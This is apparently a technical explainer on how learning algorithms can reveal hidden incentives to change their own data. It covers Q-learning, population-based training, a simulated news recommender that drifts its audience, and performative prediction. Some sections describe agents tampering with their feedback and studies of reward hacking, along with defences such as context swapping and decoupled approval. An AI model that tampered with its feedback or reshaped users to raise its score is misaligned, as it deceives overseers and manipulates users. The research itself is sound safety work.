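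Krueger and colleagues attribute this correlation to the $\epsilon$-greedy policy. Exploration triggers changes in the greedy action, and these changes produce the correlation. Random exploration alone would not, because successive actions are independent as long as the greedy action stays the same.

A further experiment supports the explanation. Krueger and colleagues rotated several Q-learners through copies of the environment, so that each one faced the previous action of a different learner. A learner's current action then no longer determined the state it faced next, and none of the learners learned to cooperate most of the time.

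If the learner could observe its previous action, it would keep four estimates, one for each entry in the payoff table. Defecting is better by 1/2 in each row, so a myopic Q-learner would defect whatever it had done before. Raising the discount factor instead, without letting the learner observe its previous action, would change little. Q-learning would add $\gamma$ times the highest current estimate to each reward, which is the same amount for both actions. For any fixed policy, defecting would still be ahead by 1/2, even at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the policy gradient pushes toward cooperation.

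### The same effect between two learners

Economists have found a similar pattern in work on pricing software, where they worry that separate algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other and remember nothing about earlier rounds. Each player has two dollars and can keep them or put them in a shared pot, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. At $g = 4/3$, subtracting 8/3 from each payoff and multiplying by 3/4 gives the payoff table above.

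They replace the random updates by their average in the limit of small, frequent steps, and assume that both learners start with the same estimates. Each then always has the same greedy action as its opponent, much as the single agent usually has the same greedy action as it had one step ago. They prove that both learners end up defecting from any start if

$$\epsilon \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

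For $g = 4/3$ this threshold is about 0.29. Below it there are two attractors. One is defection. At the other, the estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal, and the learners keep switching between the two actions but mostly cooperate. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives about −0.053 for both estimates on the scale of the one-player test, which means the learners cooperate 89% of the time.

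The experimental value was −0.07. An exact match would be surprising, because the single agent plays against its own previous move, which it sometimes made just before its greedy action changed. But the theory correctly predicts the form of the result, including its dependence on the initial conditions, and suggests that cooperation can last. The proof does not cover two learners that start with different estimates, whose dynamics can be chaotic.

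Banchio and Mantegazza trace the effect to unequal learning speeds. The estimate for a rarely chosen action is out of date, and here the estimate for cooperating dates from when the opponent was cooperating too. They prove that algorithms that update every action's estimate at the same speed never learn to play a dominated action, one that is worse whatever the opponent does. A learner can update its estimates at the same speed if, after each round, it also works out what its other action would have earned.

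Learners with memory can cooperate for a different reason. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) considers two Q-learners that observe the previous round. With small enough step sizes and little exploration, they switch with high probability from always defecting to Pavlov, a cooperative rule in which a player repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly.

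### Does the agent treat its action as evidence?

Cooperating now cannot change what the agent did a step ago. In the agent's experience, though, cooperating usually goes together with having cooperated before, and the Q-values reflect this. The Q-learner can be read as following *evidential decision theory*, which ranks actions by their expected outcome given that one takes them, whether or not they cause that outcome, because it averages rewards by action regardless of what caused them. REINFORCE can be read as following *causal decision theory*, which evaluates actions only by what they bring about, because its expected update contains only the effect of the action on the present reward.

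The comparison correctly describes what the Q-values measure, but it overstates how principled the agent is. Once the agent's current policy is known, its present action gives no further evidence about its previous one. Evidential reasoning about a single action then also favours defecting, by the same 1/2. To reach cooperation, the agent would have to treat its whole policy as the evidence and compare the long-run average of $-p/2$ across values of $p$. An agent that did this would always cooperate, from any starting point. The Q-learner's two estimates only become equal, and only in some runs.

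Statisticians call this problem confounding. The greedy action at the time influences both the previous move and the present one, and the averages mix periods with different greedy actions. The agent cooperates because of this error in its estimates, which disappears if its policy stays fixed for long enough.

Calculating the reward can also involve a decision theory, separate from the agent's. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each action. The overseer and the agent may each use causal or evidential decision theory, and Oesterheld works out when each one's theory determines the agent's behaviour.

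### What value-based learners can converge to

If the policy changes slowly, the previous action is effectively a random draw from the current policy. The reward then depends directly on the policy as well as on the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners in such problems. One example is a self-driving car that has fewer accidents and loses little time on a day when it happens to drive carefully. But if other drivers know that it is always careful, they cut it off more often.

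The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both the box and a visible prize. A predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to take the box alone. In Bell and colleagues' version, the visible prize is 5, and the box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking it alone. If $p$ is the probability of taking both, the expected rewards are $10(1-p)$ for the box alone and $10(1-p) + 5$ for both. Dividing by 10 and subtracting 1 gives $-p$ and $\tfrac12 - p$, the values for cooperating and defecting. The one-player prisoner's dilemma is therefore Newcomb's problem on a different scale, with the agent's last move in place of the predictor.

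Their main theorem concerns *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem covers learners whose choices become greedy in the limit and whose Q-values become accurate whenever their policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable. Otherwise, once the Q-values were accurate enough, another action would have a higher value and the learner would move away from the policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so in the prisoner's dilemma test the only one is to defect every time. The myopic policy gradient also leads the learner to defect every time.

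The cooperating Q-learners do not contradict this, because their greedy action keeps changing and they never stop exploring. Bell and colleagues also consider learners whose exploration dies out but whose policies never settle. They prove that if the share of each action converges in a problem with a single state, all actions with a positive share must earn the same when the agent takes them every time. Always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −1/2, so a lasting mixture of 86% cooperation and 14% defection would be impossible without continued exploration. Their conditions still allow an agent that never stops switching but defects ever more rarely.

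Some problems prevent a learner's policy from converging. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city half the time. An $\epsilon$-greedy learner always favours one city, so its policy cannot converge. For a learner that turns its Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, they construct a three-action problem in which the policy almost surely never converges, because updates push it away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close.

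### Hidden states beyond this test

The Q-learner's difficulty can arise outside the prisoner's dilemma, whenever a learner uses the same estimates for different situations and its policy affects how often each situation occurs. In the test, this made agents cooperate even though the objective was myopic. It can also stop far-sighted agents from cooperating when cooperation would earn them more reward.

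*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) gives an example of the second kind. A Q-learner faces a partner that is in a good or a bad mood, which the learner cannot observe. Defecting tends to spoil a good mood, and only cooperating can end a bad one. In one version, always cooperating earns an average of 1.58 per round and always defecting earns 1. Starting from a bad mood, the Q-learner averaged between 0.88 and 1.05 over the last 80,000 of 100,000 rounds, at every combination of exploration and learning speed that Compte tried. When the learner occasionally tried cooperating, the partner was usually still in a bad mood and cooperating earned −0.5, so the learner's estimates kept favouring defection. More exploration and faster learning helped it switch to cooperating, but also made it go back to defecting sooner.

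*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) gives a general theory of learners whose estimates are linear in shared parameters. The update field jumps wherever the greedy action changes, because the learner then collects different data. The fields on both sides of such a boundary can point toward it, holding the parameters there while the greedy action flips back and forth. Gopalan and Thoppe call this a sliding-mode attractor, and the tie between $Q(C)$ and $Q(D)$ has the same form. Gradient ascent on a smooth objective does not have this kind of resting point.

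These attractors can be good or bad. In one example from Gopalan and Thoppe, the learner could represent the optimal values exactly, and all three runs started from the same parameters with a nearly optimal policy. One run ended at the best policy, one ended at a worse policy, and one kept switching between two suboptimal policies. In another example, every run ended at the worst of the four deterministic policies. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) had shown that one mechanism can produce both the oscillation and the convergence to the worst policy. It also cites an older result that policy gradients based on complete observed returns are always stationary at the best policy the learner can represent. This need not hold if the gradient relies on learned value estimates.

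The amount of exploration can also change the set of resting points. In one example from *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025), Q-learning has zero, one or several solutions, depending on $\epsilon$. In another, raising $\epsilon$ creates a solution with the optimal policy, but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

One way around the ratifiability limit is to assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps a set of possible models of the world and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. In Newcomb's problem it found the optimal strategy of taking one box. Their implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. Such an agent would cooperate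 in the prisoner's dilemma test and so fail it, because it would account for the same policy effect that Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep hidden.

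## Population-based training exposes incentives that ordinary training leaves hidden

Krueger and colleagues trained a myopic REINFORCE learner on the one-player prisoner's dilemma, and it almost always learned to defect, as intended. They then trained many such learners in parallel and repeatedly overwrote the worst with copies of the best, without changing the rewards, the update rule or the discount factor of zero. With large populations, the learners often cooperated.

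### Copying the best learners

The procedure is *population-based training* (PBT). Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that control training but that gradient steps do not adjust. The version that matters here has four steps:

1. Train each learner separately for a fixed number of steps $T$, called the *interval*.
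2. Score every learner.
3. Overwrite the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
4. Change the hyperparameters slightly at random, for example by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2, and return to step 1.

The score that PBT selects on can differ from the quantity that the gradient steps improve. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models, gradient descent reduced an ordinary loss, while PBT selected on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Gradient descent usually cannot optimise BLEU directly.

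*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* illustrates the effect of copying with two learners and the function $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, starting from 0.9 in both parameters. Each learner's gradient includes only one parameter, a different one for each learner. When they train separately, each learner brings its own parameter to zero but leaves the other at 0.9, so the function's value stops at about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's parameters every four steps, it can build on the stronger one's progress, and the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying, and little comes from the random changes to the hyperparameters.

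Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, model PBT as two processes. Each learner descends its own loss, while copying raises a separate *fitness* $F$. When a learner copies another, it picks learner $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{F_i}$. If all learners copy in this way and their parameters are close together, one round changes the average parameter by approximately

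$$\Delta\bar\theta \;\approx\; \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\, F'(\bar\theta)$$

Copying therefore works much like a gradient step on the fitness, with the variance across the population as the step size.

In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, a learner's fitness is its reward, or its negative loss, on the last step of the interval. The gradient steps improve the same quantity but treat the data as fixed, while fitness is measured on data that the learner has already influenced. A learner that has made its own data easier gets a higher fitness and is more likely to be copied. So copying responds to the distribution term, which each learner's own gradient leaves out.

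Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training (PBT) selects the parameters themselves, many times within one training run, so it can directly favour those that shift the data. Many other methods for tuning hyperparameters have less power to do this.

### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive can be present, because acting on it would improve performance, and still be hidden from the learner. In supervised learning, for example, a model would score better on the test set if it memorised the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping those answers out of training. Krueger and colleagues argue that developers often rely on hiding incentives in this way instead of removing them, and that a harmless-looking change to the training procedure can then reveal them.

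In an experiment, a hidden incentive is easy to confuse with one that the learner fails to pursue. If a recommender doesn't drive away its unpredictable users, the reason may be that its algorithm ignores who comes back, or that working out which articles would drive them away is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

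Hiding an incentive also differs from forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change people's opinions may still change them, for example by showing someone a good argument. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to forbidding changes in opinion, because a rule against such changes would give the recommender an incentive to keep opinions fixed.

### A better prediction beyond a jump

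The supervised test has no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, both with mean zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5, in which case $y_1$ is exactly zero.

The intended solution is to predict zero for both. A prediction above 0.5 for $y_2$ increases the present loss but makes $y_1$ easy to predict at the next step. If the learner always predicts 0 for $y_1$ and $m$ for $y_2$, its long-run loss, taken as the sum of the two squared errors, is

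$$L(m) = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma^2 + m^2 & \text{if } m \le 0.5 \\ 1 + m^2 & \text{if } m > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

At $m = 0$ the loss is $1 + \sigma^2$. Just above $m = 0.5$ it is 1.25, which is lower if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. Krueger and colleagues do not give the value of $\sigma^2$ they used. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the loss is 2 at $m = 0$, rises to 2.25 at $m = 0.5$, drops to 1.25 just beyond it, and returns to 2 at $m = 1$.

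The slope is $2m$ on both sides of the jump. It equals the fixed-data gradient, because a small change in $m$ doesn't affect the data unless $m$ crosses 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the full gradient points the opposite way from the fixed-data gradient. In the supervised test, even a learner that followed the full gradient would stay at zero, because zero is a local minimum of the long-run loss.

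There is no stationary point above 0.5 either, because the gradient pushes any prediction there down until it crosses the threshold. At a learning rate of 0.01, the expected prediction shrinks by 2% per step, so it falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in about nine steps.

A population can still find the better predictions, because PBT compares the losses of separate learners and does not need a downhill path between them. Noise produces the first of these predictions. Each gradient step moves the prediction toward the latest value of $y_2$, so the prediction scatters around zero with variance $\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 1/3 and the prediction is above 0.5 about 7% of the time. If $m$ is below $\sigma$, a learner predicting above 0.5 has a lower expected loss than one predicting zero, so PBT is more likely to copy it.

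In the experiments, learners trained with plain gradient descent passed this test and almost never revealed the incentive. Learners trained with PBT and a large population often failed it, especially when the interval between rounds of copying was short. The interval matters because learners slide back toward zero between rounds, and a longer interval gives more of them time to drop below 0.5.

### Comparing actions and comparing learners

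On the prisoner's dilemma test, each defection adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 off the next. Consider two learners, one that defects 10% of the time and one that defects 90% of the time. Their expected rewards are:

| Learner | If it defects now | If it cooperates now | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects 10% of the time | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Defects 90% of the time | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

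In each row, defecting is better by 1/2, but the learner in the top row earns more on average because it usually cooperated one step earlier as well. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. REINFORCE learns to defect because it compares actions within one row, while PBT tends to copy the learner that cooperates because it compares the averages of the two rows.

### Population size and interval

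Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners with several PBT intervals. They drew each learner's initial $\theta$ from a normal distribution with variance 1. PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough.

The model of copying from above shows why the interval matters. If $p$ is the probability of defecting, each gradient step moves $\theta$ toward defection by an average of $\tfrac12\eta\,p(1-p)$, and there are $T$ such steps in an interval. The long-run reward is $-p/2$, so a round of copying moves the average $\theta$ toward cooperation by about $\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,p(1-p)$. Copying is stronger if

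$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) > \eta\, T$$

With a variance of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one round of copying is a hundred times as strong as the gradient steps when $T = 1$, and the same strength when $T = 100$. These numbers are rough, since Krueger and colleagues copy by rank and score each learner on a single noisy reward. PBT can also favour low learning rates here, because low rates slow the drift toward defection.

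Borghi and colleagues study the extreme case, in which training is so much faster than copying that each learner's parameters settle completely between rounds of copying. A learner then keeps no trace of the parameters it copied, and selection can act only through the hyperparameters. On the prisoner's dilemma test, gradient steps lead to defection whatever the learning rate, so in this limit selection would have nothing to favour.

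Population size matters because copying reduces the variety it depends on. If $N$ learners copy one another at random, the variance shrinks by an average of $1/N$ per round, which is 10% with ten learners and 0.1% with a thousand. Krueger and colleagues give a related explanation, that a larger population is more likely to contain an outlier with exceptionally good long-run performance, which PBT then preserves and spreads. On Atari games, Jaderberg and colleagues also got worse and less consistent results from populations of ten or fewer, which they attribute to a lack of diversity.

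### A longer horizon, or a correlation?

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. PBT may reveal the incentive because it evaluates learners after many steps, while REINFORCE evaluates each action by one reward. PBT may also respond to the correlation between a learner's policy and its state, as in the table of two learners. The longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because PBT produced cooperation even at an interval of 1.

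To find out whether a longer horizon can be enough, they replaced PBT with an outer REINFORCE learner that adjusts the same parameter to maximise the sum of the last $T$ rewards. Over $T$ steps, an agent that defects with probability $p$ gains $\tfrac12 pT$ from defecting and loses $p(T-1)$ to its own earlier defections, because the cost of the last defection falls outside the window. The slope of the sum in $p$ is therefore

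$$\frac{T}{2} - (T-1) = 1 - \frac{T}{2}$$

At $T = 1$, both the outer and inner learners push toward defection. Above $T = 2$, the outer learner pushes toward cooperation, more strongly as $T$ grows. The inner learner still pushes toward defection by $T/2$ per interval, so the policy can move toward cooperation overall only if the outer learner's steps are larger. In the experiment, cooperation appeared only at intervals above 1 and increased with the interval, the reverse of the pattern with PBT.

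The other control is Q-learning, which has neither an outer loop nor a longer horizon. It still sometimes cooperates, because its estimates reflect a correlation between past and present actions. So a longer horizon and this correlation can each produce cooperation without the other, and at an interval of 1 only the correlation can explain the results with PBT.

Krueger and colleagues also work through an example at that interval, with five agents and no gradient steps. All five cooperate until one, agent 1, switches to defecting. They write that PBT then copies defection back and forth between two agents in a repeating cycle. But the payoffs lead to a different ending:

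| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | None, since agent 1 copies another defector |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | None, since agent 1 copies another cooperator |
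| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

Defection spreads to one other agent and then dies out, so all the agents cooperate again after step 5. This supports the paper's conclusion that PBT can sustain cooperation better than an endless cycle would.

They do not discuss the reverse case. If all five agents defect and one switches to cooperating, it earns −1, the lowest reward, and PBT immediately overwrites it. So at an interval of 1, a population of defectors also resists change, and cooperation can spread only from learners that have already cooperated for at least two steps in a row. The experiments met this condition because the random starting policies included many that often cooperated. At an interval of 2, a lone cooperator would survive because it would score the 0 from its second step, while the defectors around it would score −1/2.

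### A simulated news recommender

The two tests show that PBT can reveal an incentive, but they are artificial. Krueger and colleagues therefore built a simulation of a news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click by ordinary supervised learning.

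The recommendations change the users in two ways. A user type's loyalty to the service rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that type of article also grows, to imitate the finding that people are more inclined to believe a story they have seen before. Loyalty changes faster than interest. If a user type has the maximum interest of 1 in the article it sees, 100 visits raise its odds of arriving about twentyfold relative to a type whose loyalty has not changed.

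They trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the user population, and ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds. PBT copied the most accurate recommenders every 10 steps and did not change the hyperparameters, so any difference came from copying parameters. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

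Drift occurs in this simulation whatever the recommender does, and a recommender that learns faster may also change its audience sooner, so more drift does not by itself show that PBT revealed an incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. The recommenders trained with PBT caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong recommenders pick up the incentive.

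The published formulas cannot produce that 60% threshold, which makes it hard to interpret. They scale each user type's interests to a vector of length 1 and convert them into click probabilities with a softmax. With ten article types, no article can then have a click probability above about 24%, so no recommender could predict 60% of the clicks. The experiment must have used a sharper click rule or another measure of accuracy. The comparison between runs with and without PBT may still be sound.

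The simulation results hold as long as the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that faster changes in interests would alter the prediction task too abruptly for PBT to favour recommenders that cause them.

### Rotating the learners

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which also kept the Q-learners from cooperating. With $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment, each learner moves to a different copy after every step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same environment before the next round.

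On the prisoner's dilemma test, learner $i$ now faces the previous action of another learner $j$, so its expected reward is $\tfrac12 p_i - p_j$. Defecting more often raises its own score and lowers the reward of whichever learner comes next, so the comparison between learners now favours defection, as the gradient does. Similarly, in the supervised test, a learner that predicts above 0.5 raises its own loss and lowers the next learner's.

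Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly its level without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that with so few learners and such frequent copying, the learner that used the environment one step earlier often has the same policy, which partly restores the link between a learner's policy and the state it encounters.

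Context swapping failed in the news simulation. Without PBT, it mainly slowed learning, and with PBT, it did not significantly change the drift. Krueger and colleagues explain that the user populations diverge, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Context swapping needs copies of the environment that stay interchangeable, and a service with real users would rarely have them.

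The failure also suggests that part of the drift with PBT may have a cause other than the incentive to change users. With 20 recommenders and an interval of 10, no recommender should have served the same users twice between rounds of copying, so it could not have benefited directly from changing them. Yet the drift remained about as large. PBT also makes the recommenders more alike, for instance, and 20 similar recommenders may push an audience in the same direction more steadily than 20 different ones. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

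### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes another approach, which needs no copies of the environment. It addresses a related problem, in which an agent can tamper with the feedback it learns from. For example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings could change the user's preferences so that high ratings are easier to get.

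In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, the *query* $k$. Training then makes the query more or less likely depending on the rating. The rating reflects the action's overall desirability, including its later consequences, so the agent can learn with a discount factor of zero.

Suppose that the action the agent carries out leads to a state $s'$ where tampering adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to every rating. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true rating, the expected update is

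$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]$$

The expectation splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, so tampering has no effect on the expected update. The same cancellation explains why REINFORCE ignores the previous action in the prisoner's dilemma test.

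Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback passes through physical blocks, whose distance from each other encodes its value, and the agent can push or carry them. These are some of the results:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
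| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from myopic training on approval. Agents trained this way did not seek out the blocks but tampered when they came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The agent with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which often escaped the detector.

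The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. It fails for an action that raises only its own rating, and Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. The method also requires accurate ratings of actions the agent did not take. In the experiments, these ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards. For a news recommender, someone would have to judge how each suggested article would affect its readers in the long run.

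Decoupling also protects only the gradient. Uesato and colleagues cite the work on PBT as one reason to study learning algorithms as well as their objectives, but none of their experiments adds an outer loop. If PBT selected learners by their observed ratings, the term $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]$ would no longer cancel, because it differs between learners. Suppose tampering adds 10 to a rating, and one learner tampers 20% of the time and another 10%. If their true ratings were equal, the first would score 1 point higher on average, and PBT would tend to copy it. Decoupled approval could therefore fail under PBT for the same reason that REINFORCE does, unless PBT used ratings that the learners could not alter.

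### Later evidence

The idea first appeared in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger later released code for repeating parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. But a search up to December 2026 found no published replication of the PBT results, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether selecting among training runs, checkpoints or settings reveals incentives for learners to change their own data.

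PBT itself has now been used to train large language models, and copying can strongly affect where their training ends too. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train populations of eight models on puzzles, mathematics, programming and tasks that involve using software. Starting from a poor choice of hyperparameters, eight models trained independently reached an average accuracy of 41% on a set of puzzles. Copying alone raised this to 70%, and copying combined with random changes to the hyperparameters raised it to 76%.

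Xu and colleagues measured only how well the models did their tasks. Their set-up would also be unlikely to reveal the kind of incentive studied here, because they scored the models on a fixed set of validation tasks. A model's answers do not change which tasks it gets next, so it cannot raise its score by making later tasks easier. The incentive would be present if a company compared versions of a recommender on live users over several weeks and kept the one with the best metrics, because each version would have had time to change its own audience.

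A related question is whether selection encourages *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing the task as intended. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and changing its prompts as alternative ways to build a policy that exploits a flawed score. On this view, selection could produce reward hacking even if the weights never changed.

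The measurements so far do not show this. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents (2026)* tests agents that generate several candidate actions at each turn and let a model pick one. Only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts involved reward hacking, and no version with selection differed significantly from its baseline. But this method selects among actions and does not copy parameters, which is the step that made PBT fail the tests.

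*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents (2026)* comes closer, because it selects whole agents over successive generations. Each generation rewrites the software around a language model, and a numerical grade determines which versions survive. Reward hacking became less common along the surviving line on programming tasks outside the selection benchmark, although the grade did not measure it. Selection also changed a behaviour it did not target in the PBT experiments, but this time the change was for the better. The study could not identify which rewrites were responsible, and it did not test whether agents learned to influence the data later used to grade them.

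## Forecasts and policies that change the world they are trained on

A recommender system changes its users a little with every visit. A published forecast can also change the event it predicts, because the people involved read it. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, some customers withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, some drivers take another road and the jam may never form. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) calls predictions like the newspaper's self-fulfilling and predictions like the app's self-negating.

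### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Suppose an event happens with probability

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

when the published forecast is $p$. After a forecast of 0 it happens 20% of the time, and after a forecast of 1 it happens 80% of the time. The forecaster retrains by publishing the frequency observed under the previous forecast. Starting from 0.9, the event happens 74% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.74, followed by 0.644, 0.586 and 0.552. Each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.6, so the forecasts converge to 0.5 from any starting point. At 0.5 the event happens half the time, just as the forecast says.

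Now score the forecasts by squared error, $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected error is

$$L(p) = f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2$$

The expected score is largest, and so worst, at $p = 0.5$ (0.25) and smallest at 0 and 1 (0.2). Retraining on outcomes converges to $p = 0.5$, the worst forecast by this measure.

This happens because the expected error is the sum of $(p - f(p))^2$, the inaccuracy of the forecast, and $f(p)(1-f(p))$, the unpredictability of the event. These terms are 0 and 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5, and 0.04 and 0.16 at a forecast of 1. A forecast of 1 is off by 20 percentage points, but it makes the event easier to predict, so the total error is 0.20 instead of 0.25.

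The two gradient terms from the opening section show how training can go either way:

| | Slope of the expected error | Effect of training near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data gradient | $0.8\,(p - 0.5)$ | Moves the forecast toward 0.5 |
| Distribution term | $-1.2\,(p - 0.5)$ | Moves the forecast away from 0.5 |
| Full gradient | $-0.4\,(p - 0.5)$ | Moves the forecast away from 0.5 |

A forecast of 0.5 is a stationary point under both gradients. Under the fixed-data gradient it is an attractor, and training converges to it from any starting forecast. The full gradient pushes forecasts away from 0.5, and they end at 0 or 1 depending on which side of 0.5 they start.

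Ordinary supervised retraining follows the fixed-data gradient. A reinforcement learner that treats its forecast as an action and its score as a reward follows the full gradient, because it compares the scores that different forecasts received. The same scoring rule can therefore produce an accurate forecaster or an extreme one, depending on the training method.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give these two kinds of endpoint general definitions. With $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ again the data that parameters $\theta$ bring about, performatively stable and performatively optimal models satisfy, respectively,

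$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Only the second definition accounts for the data that each alternative model would bring about. In the example, 0.5 is the only stable forecast, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges. It uses three numbers:

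- $\varepsilon$ limits the influence of the model. Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so its slope in the parameters rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit.

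If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition reduces to $\varepsilon < 1$, which the example satisfies with $\varepsilon = 0.6$.

The proof compares the effect of one round of retraining on two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Write $G(\theta)$ for the best model on the data that $\theta$ brings about. At $G(\theta')$, the expected loss on the data from $\theta'$ has slope zero. Replacing those data with the data from $\theta$ changes the slope by at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Since the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the new minimum cannot be far away:

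$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

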